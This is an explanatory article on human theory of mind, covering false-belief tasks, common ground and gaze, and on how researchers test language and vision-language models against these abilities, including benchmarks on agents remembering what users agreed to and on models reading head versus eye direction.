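# The components of human theory of mind and their use in testing AI systems

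## Theory of mind and the three kinds of evidence it uses

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. People use it all day without noticing. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a woman digs through her purse, and anyone watching supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. Psychologists have studied the ability since the late 1970s, first in apes and then mostly in children and in people with autism, schizophrenia or brain injury. More recently, researchers have given AI systems tests from this research and new ones modelled on them. "Mindreading" and "folk psychology" are other names for roughly the same ability, though Bambini and Lecce (2025) note in *At the heart of human communication* that the terms differ slightly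 in emphasis.

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees impute mental states to themselves and to others. They called such a system of inferences a "theory" because nobody can observe a mental state directly and because the inferences yield predictions about behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas hung from the ceiling in one tape and lay outside the bars in another. In the other two, a box stood in the way, and in one of these it had cement blocks piled on it. The trainer froze the tape, gave Sarah two photographs, only one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks.

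Premack and Woodruff favored the interpretation that Sarah thought the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to reach them. They admitted that this experiment alone could not establish it, because Sarah had climbed and reached for things herself and might have been completing a familiar sequence. Thirty years later, Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the later experiments and concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals and what others see and know, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

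Trying to explain behavior without theory of mind shows how much people rely on it. Byom and Mutlu (2013), in *Theory of mind*, retell an example from the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who asked for an explanation of a man who walks into a room, looks around and walks out again. The man might have forgotten why he came in, or he might have been looking for something and seen that it was not there. Such explanations come to mind at once, and all of them mention what the man wanted, thought or forgot. It is surprisingly hard to find a short, plausible explanation that mentions none of these.

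Attributing a mental state is different from having one. A hungry dog wants its dinner, and may never represent what any other dog wants. Attribution can also miss its target altogether. People say that a chess program is thinking about its next move, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) points out that someone can mean such a remark literally and still be wrong. So the question of whether an AI system has a theory of mind concerns what it can work out about the minds of others. It leaves open whether the system has feelings or beliefs of its own. (A purist may object that to attribute a belief is already to believe something about somebody. The tests ask only for the right answer.)

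### The false-belief task

A child who correctly predicts where someone will look for chocolate may not have thought about that person's beliefs. Bloom and German (2000), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, explain that an observer who knows the chocolate is in the basket may expect a hungry person to look there merely because the chocolate is there. As long as the person's belief is true, the belief and the facts lead to the same prediction, so the tester needs someone who is mistaken to tell which of the two the child is using.

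Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built such a test in 1983. A puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to the refrigerator. When Maxi comes back for his chocolate, the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look. A child who keeps track of what Maxi believes says the cupboard, while one who considers only where the chocolate is now says the refrigerator.

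Each child saw two stories of this kind, and the results, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reprints with the paper's abstract, improved steeply with age. No child between three and four answered both correctly, compared with 57% of those between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine. Forgetting explains little of this, since the middle group had lost track of where the object started in only about a fifth of their wrong answers. The stories then continued with the protagonist trying either to deceive a rival or to help a friend. A protagonist who wants to deceive a rival but is mistaken about where the object is will send the rival to its real location. Children who had understood the mistaken belief got this right 85% of the time.

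The version of the false-belief task that most AI researchers know dates from 1985, when Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used it to study children with autism. Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for the ball when she returns.

This question is about Sally's belief that the ball is in the basket, which is a first-order belief, or a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone's belief. If Sally sees Anne move the ball through the window, and Anne doesn't notice her, Sally knows that the ball is in the box, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. To say where Anne expects Sally to look, a person must distinguish where the ball is, where Sally believes it is, and where Anne thinks Sally believes it is. According to Byom and Mutlu, children can do some of this at six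 or seven. Mental states can be embedded further, as in "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", though Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

Children all over the world at first fail the first-order task and later pass it, typically before they start school, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that only the timing differs between cultures. Some researchers have argued that infants already understand false beliefs, but the findings conflict, and most in the field still think children reach this understanding in the preschool years. It is one step in a longer series. Preschoolers in North America and Europe first grasp that people can want different things, then that they can believe different things, then that someone can be ignorant of a fact, then that someone can hold a false belief, and finally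 that a person can feel one emotion and show another. In China, Japan and Singapore, children grasp ignorance before differences of belief.

### How people do it

Researchers disagree about how people pass such a test. According to the theory-theory, people reason from a body of rules about minds, mostly without being aware of it. One rule might be that if a person wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, she will decide to take that action. Defenders of the view disagree about where the rules come from. The psychologist Alison Gopnik holds that children develop them the way scientists develop theories, by revising hypotheses that fail. Nativists reply that children working this way on their own would be unlikely to all reach the same theory on the same timetable, and conclude that much of it is innate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy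 also describes a doubt raised by the philosopher Daniel Hutto that applies to both camps. John could predict that Betty will stop at a red light by reasoning about her beliefs and her desire to be safe, or just by knowing that most drivers stop at red lights. If much everyday prediction works the second way, a correct prediction is weak evidence that the person making it has thought about a mind.

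Simulation theory does not need most of the rules. A chess player can predict her opponent's move by imagining herself on the other side of the board, deciding what she would do, and attributing that decision to the opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) takes a comparison from Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, in which one can predict how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather either by calculating from aerodynamics or by building a model and testing it. In simulation theory, one's own mind is the model. The theory predicts that people will tend to assume others know what they themselves know, because it takes effort to keep one's own knowledge out of the simulation, and people do make this mistake. Premack and Woodruff had already considered a similar explanation for Sarah, that she might have picked whatever she would have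 done in the actor's place. They saw that this could be tested, because if it were all she was doing, her choices should not depend on who the actor was. Many theorists now think that people both theorise and simulate.

Defenders of direct perception reject the other two camps' assumption that mental states are hidden behind behaviour. Gallagher, in *Direct perception in the intersubjective context*, argues that people can often directly perceive another's intentions and feelings. For Krueger, in *Direct Social Perception*, one sees a partner's sadness in her slumped shoulders and quiet speech, and a friend's desire for a beer as he reaches into the refrigerator for a bottle. Krueger thinks that the visible expression can be part of the emotion, and he cites people with Moebius syndrome, a facial paralysis present from birth, many of whom describe their feelings as diminished. These reports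 offer some support, but they would also fit the more modest idea that expressing a feeling strengthens it. Bohl and van den Bos (2012), in *Toward an integrative account of social cognition*, also object that an unexpressed thought is much harder to perceive than a strong emotion. Sally's belief about the ball is such a thought, since an observer knows where she will look even if her face shows nothing unusual when she comes back into the room.

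### Byom and Mutlu's three components

All of these accounts concern how someone infers another person's mental state. Lindsey Byom, who works on communication disorders, and Bilge Mutlu, a computer scientist, looked at the evidence people use to do this. Working at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, they identified three components of social interaction that serve as clues. Shared world knowledge is what an observer knows about the setting, its norms, the relationships and the purpose of an encounter. A social cue is a perceptible signal of a mental state, such as gaze direction, facial expression or tone of voice. Interpretation of actions means inferring goals and beliefs from what an observer sees someone do.

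Baron-Cohen's man can illustrate all three kinds of evidence. He walks in and straight out again, and this action suggests that he meant to do something but didn't do it. If he looks at the hook by the door and frowns, those social cues narrow down what he meant to do. An observer who also knows that this is his own hallway, and that people hang keys on such hooks, will conclude that he wants his keys and thought they were there. If he were in a stranger's hallway at night, the same movements would suggest that he was a burglar.

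Byom and Mutlu then sorted existing psychological tests under the three headings. Their table, slightly condensed, runs as follows.

| Component | Kind of task | Example | Finding that Byom and Mutlu cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared world knowledge | Short written stories | Strange Stories | People with autism have more trouble than their peers explaining the stories in terms of mental states |
| Shared world knowledge | Picture stories without words | Character intention task | Adults with traumatic brain injury or schizophrenia less often choose the fitting ending |
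| Social cues | Faces | Reading the Mind in the Eyes | Adults with traumatic brain injury or autism have more trouble identifying mental states |
| Social cues | Faces and voices | The Awareness of Social Inference Test | Adults with traumatic brain injury or schizophrenia identify facial emotions less accurately |
| Interpretation of actions | First-order false belief | Wimmer and Perner's task | Children begin to pass at about four; children with autism may fail |
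| Interpretation of actions | Appearance and reality | An object that looks like something else | Children succeed more often from about four |
| Interpretation of actions | Second-order false belief | A belief about a belief | Children develop some competence between six and seven |

It would be a mistake to rely on this scheme too heavily. Byom and Mutlu say only that they are forming a "working definition", and the scheme takes up a few pages of a short review that aimed mainly to promote new experimental methods. They describe three kinds of evidence and do not assign a separate brain system to each, though their term for the components, "mechanisms", may suggest that they do. The findings in the table do not show that the components are separate abilities either. People with autism have difficulty with all three, and brain injury is listed under two. Whether the abilities are separate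 in people is an empirical question, and other researchers have divided theory of mind differently, for instance into reasoning about thoughts and reasoning about feelings.

Sorting tests by component is also imprecise. In a typical appearance–reality task, a child handles a sponge that looks like a rock, then says what it looks like and what it really is. This gives the child hardly any action to interpret. The false-belief task fits better under interpreting actions, but it also draws on world knowledge, since the child has to assume that people look for things where they left them. A test belongs under the component whose evidence it mainly varies or demands, but it usually involves the others too.

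Each of the rival accounts offers some explanation of how people use all three kinds of evidence. A theory-theorist can explain gaze with a rule (someone who looks straight at an object in good light will see it), and a simulation theorist can say that the sight of a disgusted face sets off a faint disgust in the observer. Nothing in Byom and Mutlu's scheme supports matching each component to a single account, with people theorising about the setting, perceiving the cues and simulating the actions. A designer of tests can therefore use their headings without first settling which account is right.

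### Testing a machine

Researchers now mostly test language models, which developers train to predict what comes next in a passage of text. By repeating this prediction, a model can write an answer to a question. A text-only model takes no images or sound, so a tester has to describe the Sally-Anne test in a few written sentences. A vision-language model also takes images or video, so the tester can show it a photograph of a frowning face instead of writing "Sally frowned". Those words are a described cue, a social cue that someone has already perceived and put into language.

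The worth of a test score depends partly on the test's reliability and construct validity. A test is reliable if it gives much the same result when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when the same person takes it again a week later. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives an example of how a test can be reliable but lack construct validity. In the mirror test, an experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and watches whether the animal touches its own head when it sees its reflection. Touching counts as a sign that the animal recognises itself. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass every time, but its score would not be evidence of self-recognition.

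Researchers questioned the validity of the false-belief task long before anyone gave it to a machine. The task makes demands on memory and language as well as on theory of mind, so a child may fail it for reasons that have little to do with understanding other minds. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control that Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally photographs the ball in its first location, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. The story is about as hard to follow, but the child has to reason about an outdated photograph instead of an outdated belief. A child who fails both tasks may just find such stories difficult. Bambini and Lecce find less agreement on how to assess theory of mind after early childhood, and the tests used with adults range from stories and film clips to interactive tasks.

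With language models, the main worry is instead that they may pass for the wrong reasons. Hu and colleagues describe how researchers take passing the Sally–Anne task to mean that a subject can attribute a false belief, and then take that to mean that it has theory of mind. These inferences may do little harm when the subject is a four-year-old, but each needs an argument when the subject is a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text.

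Byom and Mutlu's scheme lists the kinds of evidence people use to understand one another. They did not propose it as a test for machines, though they hoped their review would help research on artificial models of social behaviour. The review discusses many robots, but most of them are used to elicit theory of mind in human participants. Byom and Mutlu also criticised the usual tests for making the participant a spectator. The scheme would still appeal to people who design tests for AI systems because it is short, covers more than false belief, and promises a separate score for each kind of evidence. A developer could learn, for example, that a system interprets situations well but faces badly. However, a machine may get its evidence in another form and use it in another way, so it is unclear whether a list based on people can serve as a template for testing one.

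## Shared world knowledge

People usually interpret remarks and actions using what they already know. Byom and Mutlu give the example of an ordinary conversation, where a speaker replies well by drawing on knowledge of how close people like to stand, how much one tells a friend versus a co-worker, what the two people talking are trying to get done, and whether they are in a group.

Their examples mix different kinds of knowledge. Knowing how close people like to stand is general knowledge of norms and routines, which anyone can apply to strangers. Knowing that two people are co-workers, and that one has just lost a promotion to the other, is knowledge of a particular setting and relationship. Common ground is what the people in a conversation all know and know that the others know. If Ben has secretly read Ana's diary, they both know what it says, but it isn't common ground because Ana doesn't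 know that Ben has read it. People taking part in a conversation need common ground, though an observer can often understand strangers without sharing any with them.

### Common ground

"Know each other to know" is harder to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose that Ana and Ben's team always meets in room 4, and that both have read a notice moving the meeting to room 6. Ana tells Ben that she left his umbrella in "our meeting room". If Ben doesn't realise that she has read the notice, he will look in room 4. If he saw her reading it but thinks she didn't see him, he knows that she knows about the move, but he supposes that she still expects him to think of room 4, so he will look there too. If she did in fact see him, she may well have meant room 6. Any number of these layers of knowledge can be added, and each can change what the phrase should mean.

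Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall analysed this regress in 1981. In theory, a speaker who says "our meeting room" needs to know that the listener knows that she knows, and so on without end. In practice people use such phrases without effort, as *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) notes in its summary of the puzzle. Clark and Marshall proposed that people look for a situation that makes the layers unnecessary. If Ana and Ben read the notice side by side, each sees the other reading it, and both can treat the move as common ground from then on. If Ana tells Ben about the move, the effect is the same. Some common ground is indirect. Once a speaker has mentioned a house, for example, she can talk about "the door". Common ground can also come from belonging to the same community, so two doctors who have been introduced as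 doctors can use medical terms straight away.

These shortcuts sometimes fail because, as *AI and World Models* (2026) points out, each person has their own idea of the common ground, and the two ideas can differ. Clark and Susan Brennan described how people deal with this. One person presents something, the other signals that they have understood, and they carry on once the understanding is good enough for their purpose. Poelitz and colleagues recount experiments in which pairs of people described unfamiliar figures to each other and needed fewer and fewer words. In other experiments, speakers overestimated what their listeners knew, so they began with minimal descriptions and added to them when the listener seemed lost. People can therefore start with a rather poor idea of what a partner knows, as long as the partner says when something is unclear.

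### One remark, several intentions

The other two kinds of knowledge can change the meaning of a remark just as much. Suppose a woman unwraps a hideous jumper and says, "It's lovely, just what I wanted." If her grandmother spent the winter knitting it, the woman is telling a white lie. If it is from her husband, whom she had begged not to buy another jumper, she is being sarcastic. If it is from her sister, and the two have been giving each other ugly jumpers for years, she is making a joke that depends on both of them remembering. If she is at an office party with a prize for the ugliest jumper, she may be completely sincere.

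The jumper and the words are the same in every case. An observer who knew only that people thank each other for presents would guess "white lie" each time and be right only in the grandmother's case. Tone of voice would help, but someone who knows the family could often tell what was meant without it.

For *An Advanced Test of Theory of Mind* (1994), Francesca Happé wrote 24 "Strange Stories", two each of twelve kinds, including lies, jokes, sarcasm, persuasion and double bluff. In a white-lie story, Helen has waited all year for a rabbit, gets a set of encyclopedias for Christmas, and tells her parents that it is just what she wanted. The experimenter asks whether this is true, to check that the participant has followed the story, and then asks why Helen said it. Only the second answer is scored, with a point for every explanation that fits the facts and the situation. Six further stories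 about physical events, such as birds eating newly sown seeds, serve as a control.

Happé's main group was 18 autistic people who had passed first-order false-belief tasks. They averaged 15.7 out of 24, compared with 21.0 for children of about eight, 21.4 for people with intellectual disabilities and 23.7 for ten young adults. The autistic group mentioned thoughts and feelings about as often as the people with intellectual disabilities did, but their explanations more often didn't fit the story. One participant, asked why a girl calls a banana a telephone in a game, said that she wanted to fool her friend. Another, from a group of six who had failed the false-belief tasks, said the character was "having a joke" in 15 of the 24 stories. *The Strange Stories Test*, a later replication with controls matched for age and IQ, found the same pattern, and its autistic participants tended to focus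 on the remark alone.

Trouble using shared world knowledge could explain this, but so could trouble using context of any kind, social or not, a possibility Happé herself raised. Her control stories can't distinguish between the two explanations, because nobody got more than one of the six wrong.

To understand the stories, a participant has to follow the text, keep the relevant details in mind and combine them with what she already knows. Happé left each story on the table to reduce the load on memory. The group with intellectual disabilities did well despite an average verbal IQ of 57, so the test doesn't require exceptional verbal ability. Still, Eddy (2019), in *What Do You Have in Mind?*, cites studies in which scores depended on reading comprehension, IQ and executive function, the set of abilities that includes planning and working memory. *Theory-of-mind in individuals with Alström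 syndrome is related to executive functions* reports a similar link even when people with a rare genetic disorder that damages sight heard the stories or read them in braille. Bambini and Lecce note that recent research on autism gives language and vocabulary a larger role in understanding what speakers mean, and that some researchers now think such tasks can be done without theory of mind.

Happé's stories also assume knowledge of a particular culture. For *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, researchers in China changed the Christmas in Helen's story to a birthday. A child who understood why Helen would spare her parents' feelings might have failed the original version because they were unfamiliar with Christmas.

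Clinical findings are mixed. Eddy lists studies that found difficulties in autism, schizophrenia, epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease, but also others in which autistic people and people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex did as well as other people. Byom and Mutlu cite difficulties after traumatic brain injury.

### Comic strips without words

Yves Sarfati and colleagues tried to design a test that doesn't depend on language. Each of their 30 comic strips shows a character partway through an activity, such as preparing a baby's bath, and the participant picks the right ending from three pictures. The researchers avoided emotional expressions, false beliefs and interaction between characters. *Autism and intention attribution test* describes a shorter version with six such strips. One of the wrong endings closely resembles the last picture in the strip, and the other shows an everyday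 action unrelated to the story. Each correct choice earns a point. Other strips test physical cause and effect.

*A Theory of Mind investigation into the appreciation of visual jokes* reports that people with schizophrenia whose thought and speech were disorganised had particular difficulty with Sarfati's strips. When Sarfati replaced the pictured endings with sentences, every group improved, although the disorganised patients still did worst. Removing the words had therefore not simply made the task easier, because pictures also take work to interpret. Eddy adds that how much executive function contributes is unknown, and that healthy participants may do too well for the test to distinguish between them.

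A low score could also reflect a tendency to favour one answer. A patient who took every remark for a lie would get all the lies right but all the sincere and ironic remarks wrong. *Understanding communicative intentions in schizophrenia using an error analysis approach* separated this tendency from the ability to tell the intentions apart, and found that patients were worse than healthy people at recognising sincere, deceitful and ironic remarks.

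To choose the end of the bath strip, a participant needs to know what people do with babies and baths, but not what relationships the character has. The Strange Stories do describe relationships, but in both tests the participant doesn't interact with the characters, so neither measures common ground between the participant and someone else.

### The director task

Boaz Keysar and colleagues tested this in experiments they began publishing in 2000. A participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of a set of shelves holding small objects. Some compartments are closed on the director's side, so the director can't see into them, and the participant can tell which ones. The director asks for "the small candle". The participant can see three candles, but the smallest is in a closed compartment, so the director must mean the smaller of the other two. Adults often look first at the hidden candle,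 and some reach for it, though they could easily say that the director can't see it.

Keysar took this to show that listeners start from their own point of view and only afterwards correct for the speaker's, if at all. Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell objected in 2003 that the hidden candle is also the best match for the speaker's words, which biases listeners towards it. They found that when a hidden object and a visible one matched equally well, listeners favoured the visible one from early on, though the hidden one still distracted them. Paula Rubio-Fernández later argued that participants can succeed just by ignoring the closed compartments, so the task may measure attention more than theory of mind.

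These objections count against the claim that people ignore common ground at first. But people still make the errors, which fit the finding that speakers overestimate what listeners know. Even so, asking a question is evidence that people track what others know, because it makes sense only if the speaker thinks the other person may know something she doesn't. Bambini and Lecce credit Heller and Brown-Schmidt with this point. Adults therefore do keep track of what others know, but they don't always use that information when an object in plain view fits the words better.

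### Testing common ground with a model

Researchers have also given the Strange Stories to language models, but common ground requires different tests. One is Common-ToM, which *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes as arguably the first theory-of-mind dataset to use natural spoken dialogue. It is based on four real conversations, 1,710 turns in all, annotated to show what was common ground between the speakers. The model being tested isn't part of these conversations, so it still has to infer common ground between other people.

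Poelitz and colleagues paired forty people with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to solve puzzles by text chat. A "Helper" saw a pattern of four pieces and told a "Worker" how to build it from a set of 24. Some people played the Helper and others the Worker. In half of the pairs, the Helper could see the Worker's progress. The same four pieces recurred across puzzles, so each pair had good reason to settle on short names for them.

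Pairs solved more puzzles when the Helper could see the board, but they got no better with practice. People soon wrote "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". When a Worker asked whether they had placed a piece correctly, the model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. Another person had to tell it to rotate the same piece in two successive puzzles. People adapted more than the model did, and began using its ID numbers for the pieces. The study had no pairs of two humans, so the comparison with people relies on older experiments with somewhat different tasks. Newer models may also do better.

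*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tests personal agents on what they and their users have agreed. These agents are AI systems that remember a user between conversations and can act on the user's behalf. In one example, an agent offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking. The user accepts in one version of the conversation and changes the subject in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and check with the user in the second.

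An agent scores on such a pair only if it gets both cases right, so one that always acts, or always asks, scores zero. An agent that chose between the two at random would get about a quarter of the pairs right. Chen and colleagues built 800 test cases from 160 scenarios and ran them on GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash with several memory systems. The best combinations of model and memory system got 23% of the pairs right. Agents given the entire conversation got between 3% and 14%. Agents with good memory could still score low. For example, Qwen with a memory system called MemOS scored 75% on a test of keeping facts about the user up to date, but 11% on these pairs.

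Qwen and DeepSeek did much better when someone told them what the user had accepted, but Gemini still got almost no pairs right. These are DeepSeek-Flash's results, with and without step-by-step reasoning before it answers:

| What the model received | Pairs correct, no reasoning | Pairs correct, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 6% | 16% |
| The agent's proposals only | 4% | 7% |
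| The proposals, marked as accepted or not | 43% | 73% |

DeepSeek-Flash could often act properly on an agreement once someone had pointed it out, but it seldom worked out from the conversation whether there was one. Chen and colleagues also looked at what two complete agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored. The agents had recorded at least 86% of the ignored proposals they kept as confirmed information or as facts about the user. This is more serious than forgetting, because the agent's own suggestion later looks like the user's instruction.

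Clark and Brennan treat moving on as a sign that the listener has understood, but understanding an offer is different from agreeing to it. After the user changes the subject, it is common ground only that the agent made the offer. The distinction is less clear in real conversations. In a collection of real chats with AI systems, Chen and colleagues found that users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't take up 24% at all, and the agents they tested treated the two alike. All four models are also small and cheap, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

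### Testing across cultures

Other tests measure whether models know the norms of many cultures. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) uses 394 photographs of rituals, gatherings and other social scenes. GPT-4.1 described each scene and wrote multiple-choice questions about what the people in it felt, believed or meant. Two trained annotators then removed the poor questions, leaving 5,095. On a sample of 481 questions, the majority answer from human participants was correct 98% of the time.

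Al Nazi and colleagues tested ten small open vision-language models released between 2023 and 2025. When asked for an answer directly, IDEFICS-9B (2023) got 21% right and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (January 2025) got 94%. They then repeated the test without the photographs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell only from 95.7% to 94.6% on questions from one of the three image sources, and by less than three points on the other two. The researchers think the drop was small because the annotators had rejected material that showed people in an undignified light, so the kindest answer was usually right, and newer models tend to choose kind answers anyway.

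The high scores are therefore poor evidence that the models interpreted the scenes. They are not much better as evidence of cultural knowledge, since many of the questions state the relevant norm. Al Nazi and colleagues also compared regions. InternVL-3.5-8B fell to between 70% and 75% for places such as Argentina and Russia, while most models scored above 95% for Colombia and France. The comparison uses only 83 photographs across all regions, too few to conclude much about any one country.

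### Does a model share what it knows?

A language model trained on human text has a great deal of knowledge that its users also have. This could be a coincidence of knowledge, like Ben's and Ana's knowledge of what is in her diary, or common ground. Someone who asks a model for help with a thank-you note for the hideous jumper doesn't explain that people thank their grandmothers for presents. She relies on the model to know this, and a good reply relies on her knowing it too. Strangers from the same community depend on each other in much the same way. It would be unfair to require the model to work through Clark and Marshall's regress, since people don't work through it either.

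Poelitz and colleagues are more doubtful. They suggest that mutual knowledge may not be a sensible aim for people and language models, because a model can echo a user's words without any shared plan or goal behind them. This is a good reason to distrust matching vocabulary as evidence of common ground. But common ground also shows in what a partner does, so echoing is a weaker reason to think that a model could never have it.

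The greater difficulty is that a model has far more world knowledge than any of its users. People with similar backgrounds can reasonably assume that others know what they know, though this sometimes leads to mistakes. A model that assumed the same would often be wrong. It needs evidence about the particular user, including facts that training text can't supply, such as what the user agreed to last week.

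It is reasonable to say that a model and its user share knowledge of norms and routines, at least in the practical sense that each can count on the other to use it. But the small models that Chen and colleagues tested mostly had the information from a conversation but lacked common ground with the user. Of the 34 earlier benchmarks that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only six tested whether a model could establish common ground within a conversation, and none tested whether it would later act only on what the user had accepted.

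## Gaze

Knowing the situation often isn't enough to know what someone is thinking. Ben and Ana are having coffee in a café he knows very well, but he may still not realise that she is bored. If she keeps glancing at the clock while he talks, he can work it out. Byom and Mutlu count gaze among the most studied sources of evidence about other minds.

To infer from Ana's gaze that she is bored, Ben has to see which way her eyes point, find the clock in that direction, and conclude that she is attending to it and not just staring into space. Then he has to work out why she is looking at it, which takes world knowledge. If she were glancing at a slice of cake, he might suppose that she wanted it, but people look at clocks for other reasons. Someone who reads "Ana glanced at the clock" in a story can skip most of the earlier steps, because they are told what she looked at.

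### From the eyes to the mind

Adults can detect a difference of about one degree in where someone is looking. The large white area of the human eye makes this easier because it contrasts with the dark iris. *Perception Is All You Need* (2026) describes experiments in which people judged gaze much worse when the researchers reversed this contrast. Darkening one side of the white shifted the direction people perceived by 8 to 15 degrees. The head and body also provide evidence of gaze direction. In macaques, some brain cells that respond to gaze direction also take account of how the head and body are turned.

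An observer who knows the direction of someone's gaze may still not know its target, because several objects may lie close to the same line. Vida and Maurer (2012) distinguish eye contact, which shows an observer that someone is attending to her, from gaze at something else. Eye contact is simpler in one respect, since the observer doesn't have to search the scene for the target.

Inferring what a person wants from their gaze takes more than knowing what they are looking at. In 1995, Baron-Cohen and colleagues showed children a drawing of a face called Charlie, who was looking at one of four sweets around him. When they asked which sweet Charlie wanted, typical preschoolers usually chose the one he was looking at. Many autistic children did not, although they could say which one he was looking at.

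### Following, sharing and taking a perspective

Gaze following means looking where someone else is looking. A child can do this without thinking about attention, just by turning the way an adult's head turns. *The regulatory function of social referencing in preschoolers* describes a test for whether a child is doing only that. An experimenter makes eye contact with the child and then turns her head towards an object, sometimes with her eyes open and sometimes closed. A child who understands that the experimenter needs her eyes to see the object should turn only when they are open.

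In joint attention, two people attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so. Ana and Ben were doing this when they read the notice about the meeting room side by side, unlike two neighbours who watch the same bird from separate windows, unaware of each other. Joint attention is thus one way to establish common ground. Byom and Mutlu describe a brain-imaging experiment in which a virtual character moved its eyes in response to the participant's own. Areas including the medial prefrontal cortex were more active when the participant and the character looked at the same object than when they looked at different ones.

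Visual perspective-taking means working out what someone else sees. Psychologists divide it into two levels. Suppose a card with a 6 on it lies on a table between Ana and Ben. Ben uses Level 1 to tell whether Ana can see the card, and Level 2 to tell that the 6 looks like a 9 to her. According to *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), children master Level 1 first, and adults do it quickly by checking the line of sight. Level 2 takes effort because they have to set aside their own view and mentally rotate the scene. Keysar's director task requires only Level 1, since the participant just has to notice which candle the director can't see.

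### Gaze that people trust, and gaze they don't notice

Freire, Eskritt and Lee (2004), in *Are Eyes Windows to a Deceiver's Soul?*, showed children aged three to five a video of an actor hiding a toy in one of three cups. In two experiments, the actor claimed not to know where the toy was but looked towards one of the cups, moving only the eyes in one experiment and the head as well in the other. In a third, the actor's words contradicted the actor's gaze. Four- and five-year-olds used the gaze to find the toy, but three-year-olds did not. Much younger children can already follow gaze, so the four- and five-year-olds had probably learned something more, perhaps that a liar may still look at what she is lying about.

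Adults also use gaze without realising it. Mutlu and colleagues had people play a guessing game with a humanlike robot. The robot secretly picked one of the items on a table and answered yes-or-no questions about it. In half the rounds, it glanced at the item before answering. In those rounds, players needed fewer questions and less time, though most did not report noticing the glances.

Byom and Mutlu take this as evidence that the players made inferences about the robot's mind. A simpler explanation is that the glances drew the players' attention to the right item without making them think about what the robot knew. *Social cognition* reports that people automatically look where a face is looking, even if the face is consistently wrong. The glances clearly helped only when they came from a very lifelike android. A more cartoonish robot produced just a trend in the same direction. Players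 may have found it easier to imagine a mind behind the android's face, or they may have found its eyes easier to follow.

### Eyes or head?

Vision-language models could often work out where someone is looking from the direction of the head alone, as a child might. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), Zhang, Feng and colleagues examined how much the models also use the eyes. They first posted the study in June 2025 and later revised it to include newer models.

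The study used 1,360 photographs of a man looking at one of two to four objects on a table. In some photographs he turned his head however he liked. In others he pointed his head and eyes at the same object, and in the rest he kept his head still and moved only his eyes to the other objects. The camera stood in front of him or to one side, and the objects were closer together in some scenes than in others. Each model had to choose the object he was looking at from a list, and saw every photograph with 16 different wordings of the question.

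These results are for the photographs in which he moved his head freely. Gaze-LLE is a specialised gaze model, and Moondream2 is a small vision-language model with a gaze function.

| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| Gaze-LLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| Moondream2 | 78% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

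The human figures come from a pilot study in which 59 people saw photographs of two women instead. Zhang and colleagues consider the two sets of photographs about equally hard, and GPT-4o's scores support this. It got 58%, 43% and 33% on the pilot photographs and 65%, 41% and 30% on the later ones. In an earlier round of testing, 94 of 111 models did not score significantly better than chance.

The other photographs show how the models used head and eye direction. A model that followed only the head would always be right when the two agreed and always wrong when they differed, while a model that read the eyes well would do about equally well in both cases. GPT-5.2 got 45% right when they agreed and 28% when they differed.

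Zhang and colleagues also compared photographs within sets that differed only in the eyes. GPT-5.2 gave the same answer to every photograph in 58% of the sets, compared with about 20% expected by chance. When it chose either the object the head faced or the one the eyes were looking at, it chose the one the head faced 62% of the time if the objects were far apart, but only 52% if they were close together.

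Zhang and colleagues classify GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B as largely ignoring the eyes. The older GPT-4o made some use of them. As the man's eyes moved farther from the object his head faced, GPT-4o chose that object less often. This also counts against GPT-4o reading head and eye direction perfectly and picking between them at random, because then the distance shouldn't have mattered.

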